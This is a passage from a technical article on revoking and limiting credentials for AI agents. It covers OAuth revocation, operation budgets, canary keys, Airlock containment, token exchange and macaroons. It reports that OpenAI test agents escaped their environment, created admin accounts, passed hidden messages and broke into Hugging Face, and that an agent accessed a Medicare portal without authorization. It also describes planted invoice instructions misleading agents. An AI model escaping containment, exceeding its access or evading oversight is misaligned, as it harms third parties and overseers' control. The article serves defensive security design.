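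Parakhin compares revoking a credential to a problem in computer hardware. In a machine with several processors, each keeps its own copies of values from shared memory, and when one processor changes a value, the others must stop relying on their old copies. Hardware designers have used notices, time limits and agreed points at which processors fetch fresh values. A token is similarly a copy of the issuer's earlier decision. Parakhin maps the states of a well-known hardware protocol onto those of a credential, but stresses that the two are not identical, because credentials can expire and processors' copies in that protocol do not.

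### How OAuth revokes and checks tokens

RFC 7009 came out in August 2013, when its main use was to invalidate tokens after a user logged out of a website or removed an app. The program that received the token, which OAuth calls the client, sends it to a dedicated address at the issuer. The issuer checks who is asking and whether the token belongs to that client, then invalidates it.

R can therefore hand back its own token when it finishes. A finance manager can't revoke R's token this way, and if R is following planted instructions, it can't be relied on to return the token. The standard lets issuers offer users and administrators another way to withdraw permission, and a company that runs agents needs one. The company also needs a way for the platform to report that R has stopped if R crashes before sending the request.

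If the issuer reports success, the client must stop using the token. The issuer gives the same response for a token that was already invalid, since the purpose of the request has been met either way. If the issuer reports that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume the token still exists and may retry later.

A gateway may keep accepting a token after the issuer has invalidated it. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some servers may learn of the change before others, and they ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no maximum. The delay depends mainly on the kind of access token, and they describe three designs that correspond to three of Parakhin's strategies.

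A self-contained token carries its scope, its expiry time and the issuer's signature. The gateway can verify it quickly without contacting the issuer, but the signature proves only that the issuer once approved those terms. To revoke the token immediately, the issuer must send the gateway another message, an approach called the notification strategy. No standard for such messages existed in 2013. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes the foundation's Shared Signals Framework as a way to send them in close to real time. If a message is lost, the gateway doesn't learn that the token was revoked.

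The token can instead be a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The gateway then has to look up the record every time an agent presents the token, so the interval c is zero and a revoked agent's calls succeed only during the network delay. The remaining design pairs a short-lived access token with a refresh token, and its limit is v × L unless the issuer can also revoke access tokens.

Two years later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup. The gateway proves its identity to the issuer and submits the token that R presented. The issuer must perform every check that applies, including whether the token has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether this gateway may accept it. It replies with an "active" field set to true or false. The issuer can include the scope and expiry time of an active token, but it should not explain why a token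 is inactive, so that the gateway learns no more than it needs.

Gateways may cache (store and reuse) the answers, but never past the token's expiry time. How long they cache an answer is the interval c in Parakhin's formula. Richer leaves this to designers, who have to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of a revocation against the traffic from more frequent checks. For highly sensitive systems, he describes turning the cache off.

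If the company runs 200 copies of R at once, they make 4,000 calls a second, and without a cache the gateway must make 4,000 lookups a second. If the gateway keeps each answer for five seconds, it makes only 40 lookups a second, but an agent can make up to 110 more calls after its token is revoked, instead of 10.

### What an operation budget costs

South proposed limiting credentials by execution count in October 2025, a few months before Parakhin's paper. He describes revocation as largely unsolved where agents pass on tokens without contacting the issuer, and considers time-based expiry ill-suited to very fast agents. A strict limit on the number of operations at least makes the possible damage predictable when nobody can guarantee that a revocation will arrive promptly.

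Limiting the number of calls per credential increases the issuer's work. Suppose 200 copies of R run at once, and five new ones start every second to replace those that end. With a 300-second lifetime, each copy needs one credential, so the issuer creates five a second. With a budget of 50 calls per credential, each copy needs 16 credentials for its 800 calls, so the issuer creates 80 a second. Checking for revocation every five seconds instead would take 40 lookups a second, half as many requests, but a revoked copy could make up to about twice as many calls.

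A lifetime of 2.5 seconds would allow the same 50 calls at R's normal speed, and would also require 80 credentials a second. The budget has two advantages. A thief working at 200 calls a second could make 500 calls with the 2.5-second token but only 50 with the budget. The token could also expire while R is waiting, perhaps for the language model to choose its next step, whereas the budget shrinks only when R makes a call.

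Parakhin calculates the overhead as one renewal per n calls, or 2% with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of 10. R would renew 15 times, which would add 1.5 seconds if each renewal took a tenth of a second. It could avoid the pauses by requesting its next credential before using up the current one, but it would then briefly hold credentials for nearly 100 calls.

Frequent renewal also makes R more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer went down, R would run out of calls within 2.5 seconds. A smaller budget limits what R can do after revocation, but it also means outages interrupt more tasks.

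Rate limiting, a more common precaution, caps calls per second. It reduces v in the first three formulas but leaves a revoked credential valid. If the gateway allowed two calls a second, a copied token could make at most 600 calls in its 300 seconds. But R would need 400 seconds to make its 800 calls, so its token would expire before it finished.

### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested the four strategies in a simulation with three business scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 120 runs in all. Time in the simulation passes in ticks, which have no fixed length in seconds. The table shows the average number of calls that agents made after revocation.

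| Scenario | Notify | Check at intervals | Wait for expiry | Operation budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sales agent | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Chain of banking agents | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Agent that suddenly speeds up | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

In the sales scenario, one agent synchronises customer records at a constant 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. A revocation notice takes five ticks to arrive, a credential lasts 60 ticks and the budget is 50 calls. Multiplying these values gives the results in the table exactly, and all ten runs are identical because nothing in the scenario is random. This confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it is no evidence about how real gateways and networks behave. Parakhin's headline result, that the budget allowed 120 times fewer calls than expiry, comes from the chosen lifetime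 and budget. With a lifetime of one tick, expiry would have allowed 100 calls, twice the budget.

For checking, Parakhin's prediction of 2,400 calls matches the result, but it uses a network delay of one tick, while the configuration lists five. With a delay of five ticks and a check every 23 ticks, the formula gives 100 × (5 + 23), or 2,800 calls. The order of the strategies is the same with either delay.

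The banking scenario has ten agents and a chain of delegation three levels deep. Each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and revocation comes at tick 100. Notification does best, but the strategies differ little because the agents are slow. At an average of half a call per tick, a budget of 60 calls lasts about 120 ticks, which is also the lifetime of a credential in this scenario. By tick 100, the credentials have only 20 ticks left and each agent has only about ten calls left. Three agents with ten calls each would make 30 calls, close to the observed 29.9 and 32.3.

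The budget was the least predictable strategy in this scenario, with a standard deviation of 13.0 calls, compared with about three for each of the others. Stale permission also lasted longest under the budget. The longest case in each run averaged 37 ticks, compared with 20 under expiry and 10 under notification. No credential exceeded its budget of n calls in any run, but a chain of agents has several credentials, which together can allow more than n calls.

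In the remaining scenario, an agent starts making 12 calls a tick at tick 50, and a monitor that scores its behaviour triggers revocation. Checking allows a tenth as many calls as notification. Parakhin explains that the agent kept working for the ten ticks the notice took to spread, while the next scheduled check came soon after the alarm. But the revocation reached the checking agent in about two ticks on average, although the configuration lists a network delay of ten. As in the sales scenario, the simulation seems to have favoured checking more than its settings would suggest.

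The settings also heavily influence the comparison with expiry, in which the budget allowed 184 times fewer calls. Credentials last 3,000 ticks but the simulation stops at tick 300, so none expire. A longer run would have produced an even larger ratio.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The simulation cannot support a threshold in seconds, because its ticks could represent any length of time. The formula doesn't justify choosing ten either, because a five-second token at that speed allows 50 calls, the same as the budget. The three scenarios do show that no strategy is always best. A company has to know how fast its agents work and how quickly its messages arrive before it can choose one.

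### Who counts the calls?

In Parakhin's design, the agent keeps its own count and contacts the issuer when the count reaches zero. An honest agent would do this, but someone who has taken over R or copied its token would ignore the counter. The limit of n therefore holds only if the gateway does the counting, which means storing a number for every active token and updating it on every call. The other strategies have the same problem, because a notice that reaches only a misled agent won't stop it.

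Calls are harder to count when R can use its token at several gateways. If three gateways each keep a separate count, a budget of 50 allows 150 calls. The issuer could give R a different token for each gateway and divide the 50 calls between them, but R might then run out at the gateway it needs while calls go unused at the others. Each helper that R starts may also have its own budget.

The gateways could share one counter. Zhou and Zhang explain, for a purchasing limit that two agents share, that checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it must be a single indivisible step. Otherwise two gateways could both see that R has one call left, and both accept a call. A shared counter also makes every call wait for a message to another machine, and the gateway could check at the same time whether the token has been revoked. That check would limit a revoked R to the ten calls that fit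 into the network delay, instead of 50, so the budget would add little protection. Operation budgets make most sense where one gateway can count locally and contacting the issuer on each call would be too slow.

Failed connections complicate the count further, because if R sends a request and receives no reply, it doesn't know whether the call succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving every attempt at the same operation the same identifier, so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying out the operation twice. But until someone establishes what happened to the first attempt, the gateway cannot safely return the reserved call to the budget.

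Parakhin acknowledges that the budget limits how many operations an attacker gets, not how much harm they do. An attacker with 50 calls left would pick the 50 most harmful ones, and even one call can do all the damage. If the invoice tool accepts broad searches, a single call could return every invoice in R's scope, and M could send the whole report to the wrong person in one email.

The issuer could set different budgets for different operations, such as 50 calls for reading invoices and one for making a payment. With a budget of one, the agent needs a new credential for every payment, so the issuer decides on each one. But an agent that already holds an unused credential when someone withdraws its permission can still make that payment. For such operations, the gateway would do better to check with the issuer immediately before acting and never reuse an earlier answer. A payment could still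 go through if the withdrawal reached the issuer just after it replied.

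## When an agent is gone before anyone notices a problem

Parakhin's limits on calls after revocation all start at the moment the issuer records a withdrawal. Before that, a person or a program has to notice that something is wrong and decide to act. The total time for which a misused permission keeps working is a sum:

exposure = detection time + decision time + enforcement time

Detection time runs from the first misuse until an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. Decision time runs from the alarm until the issuer records the revocation, and enforcement time runs from that record until the gateway refuses calls.

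Suppose a planted line on an invoice misleads R at second 5. R has 35 seconds left, enough for 700 calls. A monitor raises an alarm after 20 seconds, software takes 5 seconds to decide to revoke R's access, and the gateway learns of the decision half a second later. R makes 510 calls before the gateway stops it, and revocation prevents the other 190. If the alarm takes 60 seconds instead, R has already made all 700 calls and been gone for 25 seconds when the alarm arrives, so even instant enforcement would not prevent any of the calls.

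The number of seconds of misuse that revocation prevents is therefore

max(0, A − exposure)

where A is the time for which the misuse could otherwise have continued. For R, A is the rest of its own life. For a thief with a copy of R's bearer token, A lasts until the token expires. In the example with the slow alarm, the gateway starts refusing the token at second 70.5, which costs a thief working at R's pace 4,590 calls. Revoking a token after its agent has stopped is still worthwhile if someone may have copied it, but it does nothing about the agent's own calls.

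### A decoy credential as an alarm

Few people could open an alert, understand it and respond within 35 seconds, so software has to detect the problem and decide how to respond for agents like R. One method is to plant a canary credential, a fake key that no legitimate program needs. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this with language-model agents attacking a small invented records service. One page of the service leaked its real key. In the defended version, the page gave out a canary key instead. If a client used the canary key, the gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes, even if it also had a valid key.

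In one run with five attacking agents, the gateway cut off three of them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait. Detection took almost all of that time, because the gateway acted as soon as an agent first used the bait key. It refused the three agents' 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy server, and the gateway refused the attacker's next request for records at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. This single measurement suggests that enforcement accounts for less than 1% of the time between serving the bait and cutting off an agent.

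Two of the three detection times are longer than R's lifetime. Even if R had received the bait the moment it started, the fastest alarm would have stopped it only one second before it would have ended anyway.

Automatic decisions can also be wrong. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the leaky page, used the decoy key it found there instead and lost its access. Decoys depend on honest users having no reason to touch them, but a language model may try any credential that looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends reversible blocks for this reason. For R, though, a 15-minute block would last more than 22 times as long as the agent, so P would have to start a replacement under a new identity. If P had been misled, it could get around the block in the same way.

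The decoy identified attackers but did not measurably reduce theft. In 60 sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters, the attacker exported the records in all 20 sessions where the page leaked the real key. It exported nothing in the 20 sessions where the page was gone or the 20 where the page served the decoy. The gateway used the decoy to identify and block the attacker in 19 of the 20 decoy sessions. In both sessions where a real key was also within reach, an agent ignored the decoys and took the real key. These were small models attacking one simple service. In the run with the 39-to-59-second alarms, the agents were also requesting the records from an address that didn't exist, so that run is not evidence that revocation prevented a theft.

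### Delays in three real incidents

Outside the laboratory, detection has taken days or weeks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence connecting them to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first revocations to 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

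An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal software store to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, after the store had failed and a second alert had led to a closer look. Delivering revocations faster would not have shortened those eight days, because the delay was in deciding to revoke.

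The Medicare case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. By 12 August, up to 55 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Agency staff read the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it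 should have responded better.

Revocation can achieve more after a slow detection if the stolen access is long-lived. Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for company websites, held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' other systems. In Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that attackers used stolen tokens to export data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of customer databases, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. According to a Salesloft notice of 20 August, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), the problem was detected that day. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens the same day.

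Detection had taken 12 days, but the tokens still worked, so revoking them stopped the attackers from using them again. Revocation could not recover the exported data, which the attackers had searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers had to find and replace those credentials themselves. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens, 19 days after the attackers had used them.

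### What is left to withdraw

If an alarm arrives after R has stopped, an administrator can still withdraw related permissions. The template in the table below is the stored description that P uses to start invoice readers. It includes their instructions and the access they may request.

| What to withdraw | What this prevents | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| copies of R's token | calls by whoever copied it | nothing, since R has stopped |
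| tokens of sibling agents | misuse by agents with the same instructions or inputs | their legitimate work |
| the template, or the policy that approved R's access | the same access for the next invoice reader | every task that uses the template or policy |
| P's right to create agents | replacements for R | the rest of the supplier report |

The last two are easy to neglect because neither is a credential that R held. If text on an invoice made R fail, a new reader that opens the same invoice may fail the same way. P might start that reader automatically after getting no usable result from R.

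OpenAI's first response did not stop new agents from exchanging messages as earlier ones had. On 5 and 6 July, it revoked the agents' credentials, took the compromised software store offline, stopped giving new workloads the credential that many agents had shared, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July new agents found another way to leave each other messages in the software store. OpenAI notes that the new agents' model had been in training while earlier agents were exchanging messages there, so the habit may have survived in the model, which revoking credentials would not change. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on containing faults that spread between agents, reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

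From 20 July, OpenAI withdrew far more, removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabling 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and blocking the evaluation from running. By 23 July it had shut down all known workloads that used the same family of models, although it found one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. These steps removed the means of creating more such agents but also stopped legitimate research.

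OpenAI could not withdraw some of the access itself. The agents had used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed on the public internet. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. In the Medicare case, the agent had used no private account or password, so there was no credential to revoke at the portal, and the agency had to fix the weakness.

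### Stopping what other agents have already read

R's output can also do harm after R is gone. Suppose R copies a false account number from a planted invoice into its notes, and M reads them. M can then use its own valid token to email the number to the supplier, so revoking R's token would not stop the email.

Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' system, deals with this situation. A supervising program on each machine handles every message, file access and outside action by the agents there, and records them in a journal. The agents never hold credentials for outside devices. A central controller combines the journals into a graph of which agent used whose output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller follows the graph forward and marks as tainted every agent that read it, every agent that later read something from those agents, and so on.

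The controller can then apply a full quarantine, which pauses all tainted agents and holds back their pending actions, or a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of blocks that separates the tainted agents from the actions that need protection while interrupting the least healthy work, as estimated for each block. Quarantine would pause M, while the minimum cut might withdraw only its permission to send mail and let it continue formatting the report.

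A block is useful only if it arrives before the action it is meant to prevent. The controller therefore counts a block only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the current time, β is a 50-millisecond allowance for planning, L is the expected time for the block to reach the machine and take effect (400 milliseconds by default), and d is the earliest time at which the action could happen. If M could send its email within 300 milliseconds, the controller could not count on stopping it. It can block more than it needs at first, and it releases the surplus only once the machines have confirmed the blocks.

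In one test, a planning agent in a smart-home service supplied a faulty schedule once, at the start. When the alert came 15 seconds after another agent had begun using the schedule, seven wrong lamp commands had typically taken effect and 13 were still to come. Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the remaining commands, while Airlock prevented all of them but could not undo the first seven.

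Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls in A2A and in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They inserted faulty data into workflows of seven agents and counted the runs in which no harmful action followed the alert.

| Response to the alert | Runs without later harm | Median healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
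| LangGraph, cancel the whole run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The last column excludes work that the agents had to redo. In matched runs of this test, the difference between Airlock's two options, quarantine and the minimum cut, was not statistically significant. But when faulty agents kept creating other agents as fast as the test allowed, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the minimum cut kept all of it.

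These are good results for containment, but the experimenters triggered the alerts themselves and told the controller exactly what was faulty. Early alerts came about a second after the faulty output and late ones about ten seconds after that, far less than the 55 days of the Medicare case. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults where an agent exceeded its permissions or resource limits, all within 649 milliseconds. But they would not detect a false account number in notes that R was allowed to write.

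Scale is another difficulty. With 63 simulated sites, journal entries reached the controller 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harm after the alert. R would have started and finished before the controller read its first entry. Airlock also assumes that agents don't try to evade it and that every action passes through its supervising programs. T's company would have to install those programs too, or the controller would lose track of M's data once M passed it to T.

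### Records that outlive the agent

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August only because it still had records of runs from June. Investigators cannot question R or inspect its memory after it is gone, so the platform has to record what they will need while R is running.

| Record | Entry for R | What investigators can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | P, the finance manager's task, the template | which other agents came from the same source |
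| Grants | each token's identifier, scope and lifetime, and the rule that allowed it | what R could have done |
| Calls | time, action, resource, token and result for all 800 | what R did |
| Children | agents R started, and its delegation to S | where R's permission went |
| End | second 40, work completed | which later calls cannot have come from R |

The end time can also help detect theft sooner. If the gateway receives that time promptly, it can treat any call made with R's token in the 260 seconds after R stops as a sign of theft, except for calls already in transit. R's own token then serves as a canary token, so no one has to plant a fake one.

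The platform should write these records itself, because a misled agent may leave things out. In Airlock, the supervising program records a new task in the same database transaction that queues it for an agent, so an agent cannot hand work to another without leaving an entry. The program also records what each agent read. If an agent does not declare which of its inputs it used, the controller assumes it used all of them, which may mark some healthy work as tainted but misses less tainted work.

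Each log entry has to identify a single agent. Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one credential for the software store, and an entry with only a shared credential cannot show which workload made the call. The log should contain a fingerprint of each token, not the token itself.

The log also needs protection from anyone it might incriminate. The Drift attackers deleted the query jobs they had run, but Larsen and colleagues found the separate logs intact. Ghifiardi's laboratory linked its log entries in a hash chain, where each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But the entries were unsigned, so anyone able to replace the whole log could have calculated a new, consistent chain. Keeping copies of the latest fingerprint on a separate system would expose such a replacement.

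A company has to keep records for at least as long as it might take to detect a problem. With 200 copies of R running at all times, the log grows by about 346 million calls a day, or about 19 billion over 55 days. The company could keep the details of routine calls for less time and the much smaller records of creators, grants, children and end times for longer. It would still know which agents had existed and what they were permitted to do, but it might not be able to tell which invoices a particular agent had opened. The manager's company has none of these records for U, so it depends on T's company having made them and being willing to share them.

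## What a spawned agent receives from its parent

How a child agent gets its access affects how much a company can find out about the child and whether the company can withdraw that access separately. In the supplier report so far, the issuer created a new token for R. P could instead have shared its own token with R, or made a restricted copy of that token for R without contacting the issuer.

### Reusing the parent's token

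R can reuse P's token without extra software, and can then do everything that P can. If M also uses the token, nobody can tell from the log which of the three made a call. The credential that OpenAI's test workloads shared had the same problem. If DPoP ties the token to P's private key, R also needs a copy of that key, and the proof no longer distinguishes R from P.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, gives a new child agent its parent's saved logins to fall back on.

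### Exchanging it for a new token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another. For R, an exchange could go like this:

1. R sends the issuer a subject token, which represents the finance manager, and an actor token, which represents R. It can also name the tool it wants to use and the scope it needs.
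2. The issuer checks both tokens against its own rules. The subject token may contain a field naming who is allowed to act for the manager.
3. The issuer returns a new token with its own scope and expiry time.

The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the manager, so the invoice tool cannot distinguish R from the manager. Under delegation, it names the manager as the subject and R as the actor, and the issuer can nest P inside R's entry as an earlier actor. An investigator would much prefer delegation because the token can then record the whole chain from the manager through P to R.

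However, the gateway can make little use of that route. Jones and colleagues require it to consider only the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as informational only. If P is compromised, a gateway that follows the standard cannot refuse R's calls just because P appears in the history. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses this case by separating the most an agent may ever do from what it may do now. A report that P is compromised would reduce what R may do now, while R's token stayed valid. The proposal is a model without experiments, and it depends on somebody detecting and reporting the compromise.

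The history may also get lost between companies. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to record delegated actors across different kinds of token. T's company might therefore be unable to interpret the history in M's token.

### Narrowing a token without the issuer

An exchange requires the issuer to be available each time an agent starts a child. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

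Suppose the invoice service has a secret key, K, and gives P a macaroon made up of an identifier and the code s₀. P wants R to read only supplier 114's invoices, and only until 10:05, so it adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = 114")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 10:05")

P gives R the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When R makes a call, the gateway repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the call concerns supplier 114 and that the time is before 10:05. To remove the time limit, R would need s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. R can add another restriction, such as "read only", by using s₂ as the next key. Macaroons thus enforce attenuation, the rule that a delegated permission can be no wider than its source.

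Biscuit, a newer token format, follows the same rule but uses public-key signatures, so a gateway can check a token without holding the secret that created it. Only a service that knows K can check an ordinary macaroon. Macaroons are bearer tokens, so P may also want to restrict R's macaroon to R's network address.

### Withdrawing a child's access

| How R got its access | To stop R alone | If the issuer withdraws P's token |
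|---|---|---|
| P's own token | impossible without stopping P and M too | R stops |
| exchange | the issuer revokes R's token | R continues, unless the issuer also revokes R's token |
| offline narrowing | the gateway needs some way to recognise R's copy | R stops, even if the issuer has never heard of it |

After an exchange, the issuer can find R's token because the issuer created it. But Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. They accept that passing a revocation on to the new token may be desirable, but leave that to each implementation.

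With macaroons, the issuer may have no record of R, but it can still stop R because every copy derived from P's macaroon contains the same identifier, which the gateway can refuse. Stopping R alone is harder. If P gave another child the same restrictions, the two macaroons are identical. P could add a unique label for each child, but someone would have to record the labels, and the company may no longer trust P to do it.

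Birgisson and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the third-party caveat, a restriction that R can satisfy only with fresh proof from another service. If that service checks for revocations, the company can refuse to give R the proof. P can still create children offline, but they again need an online service to work.

### Why a limit on each token does not limit a family

Suppose an agent with a five-minute token starts a child just before the token expires. The child exchanges it for its own five-minute token, and does the same just before that token expires. Four such tokens keep the access alive for about 20 minutes. A longer chain could continue all day, and an auditor who looked at any single token would find nothing wrong.

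The issuer can prevent this by capping each child's expiry at its parent's:

child's expiry = the earlier of (parent's expiry, now + 5 minutes)

All four tokens would then expire at minute five. RFC 8693 permits this cap but does not require it. It also allows the issuer to add a refresh token where work must continue after the original credential becomes invalid, so the cap must cover refresh tokens too. Macaroons apply the cap automatically. P's time limit stays in every copy, and a gateway accepts a call only if all the restrictions hold, so R cannot extend the limit by adding a later one.

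The cap can interrupt legitimate work. If P has 10 seconds left on its token and starts R, which needs 40 seconds, R fails partway through. P has to renew its token before starting R, which at least gives the issuer a chance to check whether the manager still wants the report.

Limits on the number of calls have the same weakness. If P has a budget of 50 calls and gives the same budget to each of 200 children, the children can make 10,000 calls in total. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because each child's budget is no larger than P's. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two children can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last call, and narrowing alone cannot determine which one.

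### What a shared budget costs

The 200 children could share a budget of, say, 1,000 calls, enforced either by a shared counter or by giving each child five calls. A shared counter delays every call and stops all work when its machine is unreachable. Fixed shares may leave one child short while another has calls to spare. The same choice arises when one agent uses several gateways.

Zhu and Wang prove that no design avoids this choice. When two children lose contact with each other, neither can tell whether the other has used the last shared call. Letting both use it risks exceeding the budget, so a child that must keep working while cut off needs calls reserved for it.

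Returning unused calls is also risky. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller treats A as dead and returns its share, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although neither exceeded its allocation.

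Their remedy is to keep A's share reserved until trustworthy evidence shows whether the payment happened. If none arrives, the share is lost for good. They prove that this keeps the total within the budget, provided every payment passes through a gateway that checks the reservation. They tested the design on small formal models and two deliberately crashed processes, so the results support its logic more than its performance in a real payment system. The problem is common enough, since Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

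### Limits on depth and number

A company can also limit the number of agents created. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agent permissions, includes depth-bounded delegation, in which permission can pass through at most K steps. A depth limit alone does not cap the total, since all 200 children in the example are only one step from P. A limit on children per agent doesn't cap it either, because even two children per agent can produce any number of agents if the chain never ends. With both limits, the total is finite but can still be large. If each agent may start ten children and permission may pass through three steps, P can have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants.

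It also matters whether the limit applies to children running now or to all children ever started. An agent allowed ten children at once, each lasting 40 seconds like R, can start 900 in an hour. A limit on the total would prevent that, but it might also stop a long report before P had covered every supplier.

*L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, combines several of these controls. An agent may have no right to start children, a right to start only children that end when the call that created them returns, or a right to start lasting ones. The parent lends each child part of its own budget, and the software blocks any loan larger than what the parent has left. When the child ends, the loan returns to the parent. The mathematical guarantee for these loans covers one batch at a time, not everything a parent and its descendants ever do. No such software could count U either,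 because T starts it on another company's machines.

### What holds along a chain of agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves two results about delegation. In the proposed system, software outside the model calculates each agent's scope as the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role. It also gives every resource r a harm score, b(r), between 0 and 1. The resources that an agent can reach are

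permitted resources ∩ {r : b(r) ≤ β − c}

where β is the agent's harm budget and c is the amount already used.

One theorem is that a child can never reach more than its parent. The child's permitted resources are part of its parent's, its budget is no larger, and it inherits the amount its parent has used. The two sets whose overlap determines what an agent can reach therefore either shrink or stay the same. The proof requires consistent scores and usage that carries over at every step, so it would fail if a new child started with c, the amount used, at zero.

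The theorem compares each agent with its ancestors, not with its siblings. If P has a budget of 1 and has used 0.4, R and M can each inherit the remaining 0.6. If the software keeps separate accounts for R and M, together they can use 1.2 without contradicting the theorem.

The other theorem concerns forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. Suppose the company's list includes, for each forbidden outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires, and the gateway checks each action against everything done earlier in the session. Then no sequence of accepted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The list must be complete and must not change during the session. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of attempts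 succeeded. An attack split between two sessions also got through.

The supplier report shows a difficulty with this approach, because R reads invoices and M emails the results, the kind of combination a company would forbid. Muruaga lets a session's declared purpose permit such a pair, but the theorem then no longer covers it. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions also lowered agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some refused actions, and by 13.9 points without such approvals.

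### How much of this existing software provides

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and ask whether the attacker still cannot exceed the permission delegated to the agent. They derive eight requirements from this and judge how far existing standards can meet each one. Their ratings for the formats described above are:

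| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| permission traceable to a person | yes | yes | yes |
| each delegation can only narrow | partly | yes | yes |
| token tied to its holder | no | partly | partly |
| short lifetime | yes | partly | partly |
| automatic replacement of keys | no | no | no |
| revocation that reaches gateways promptly | no | partly | partly |
| complete log that reveals tampering | partly | no | partly |
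| decisions made outside the model | no | yes | yes |

The ratings come from reading the specifications, and some are debatable. For example, macaroons get a "yes" for traceability, but the chain of codes only proves that R's macaroon was derived from the original. It doesn't name the agents that passed it on.

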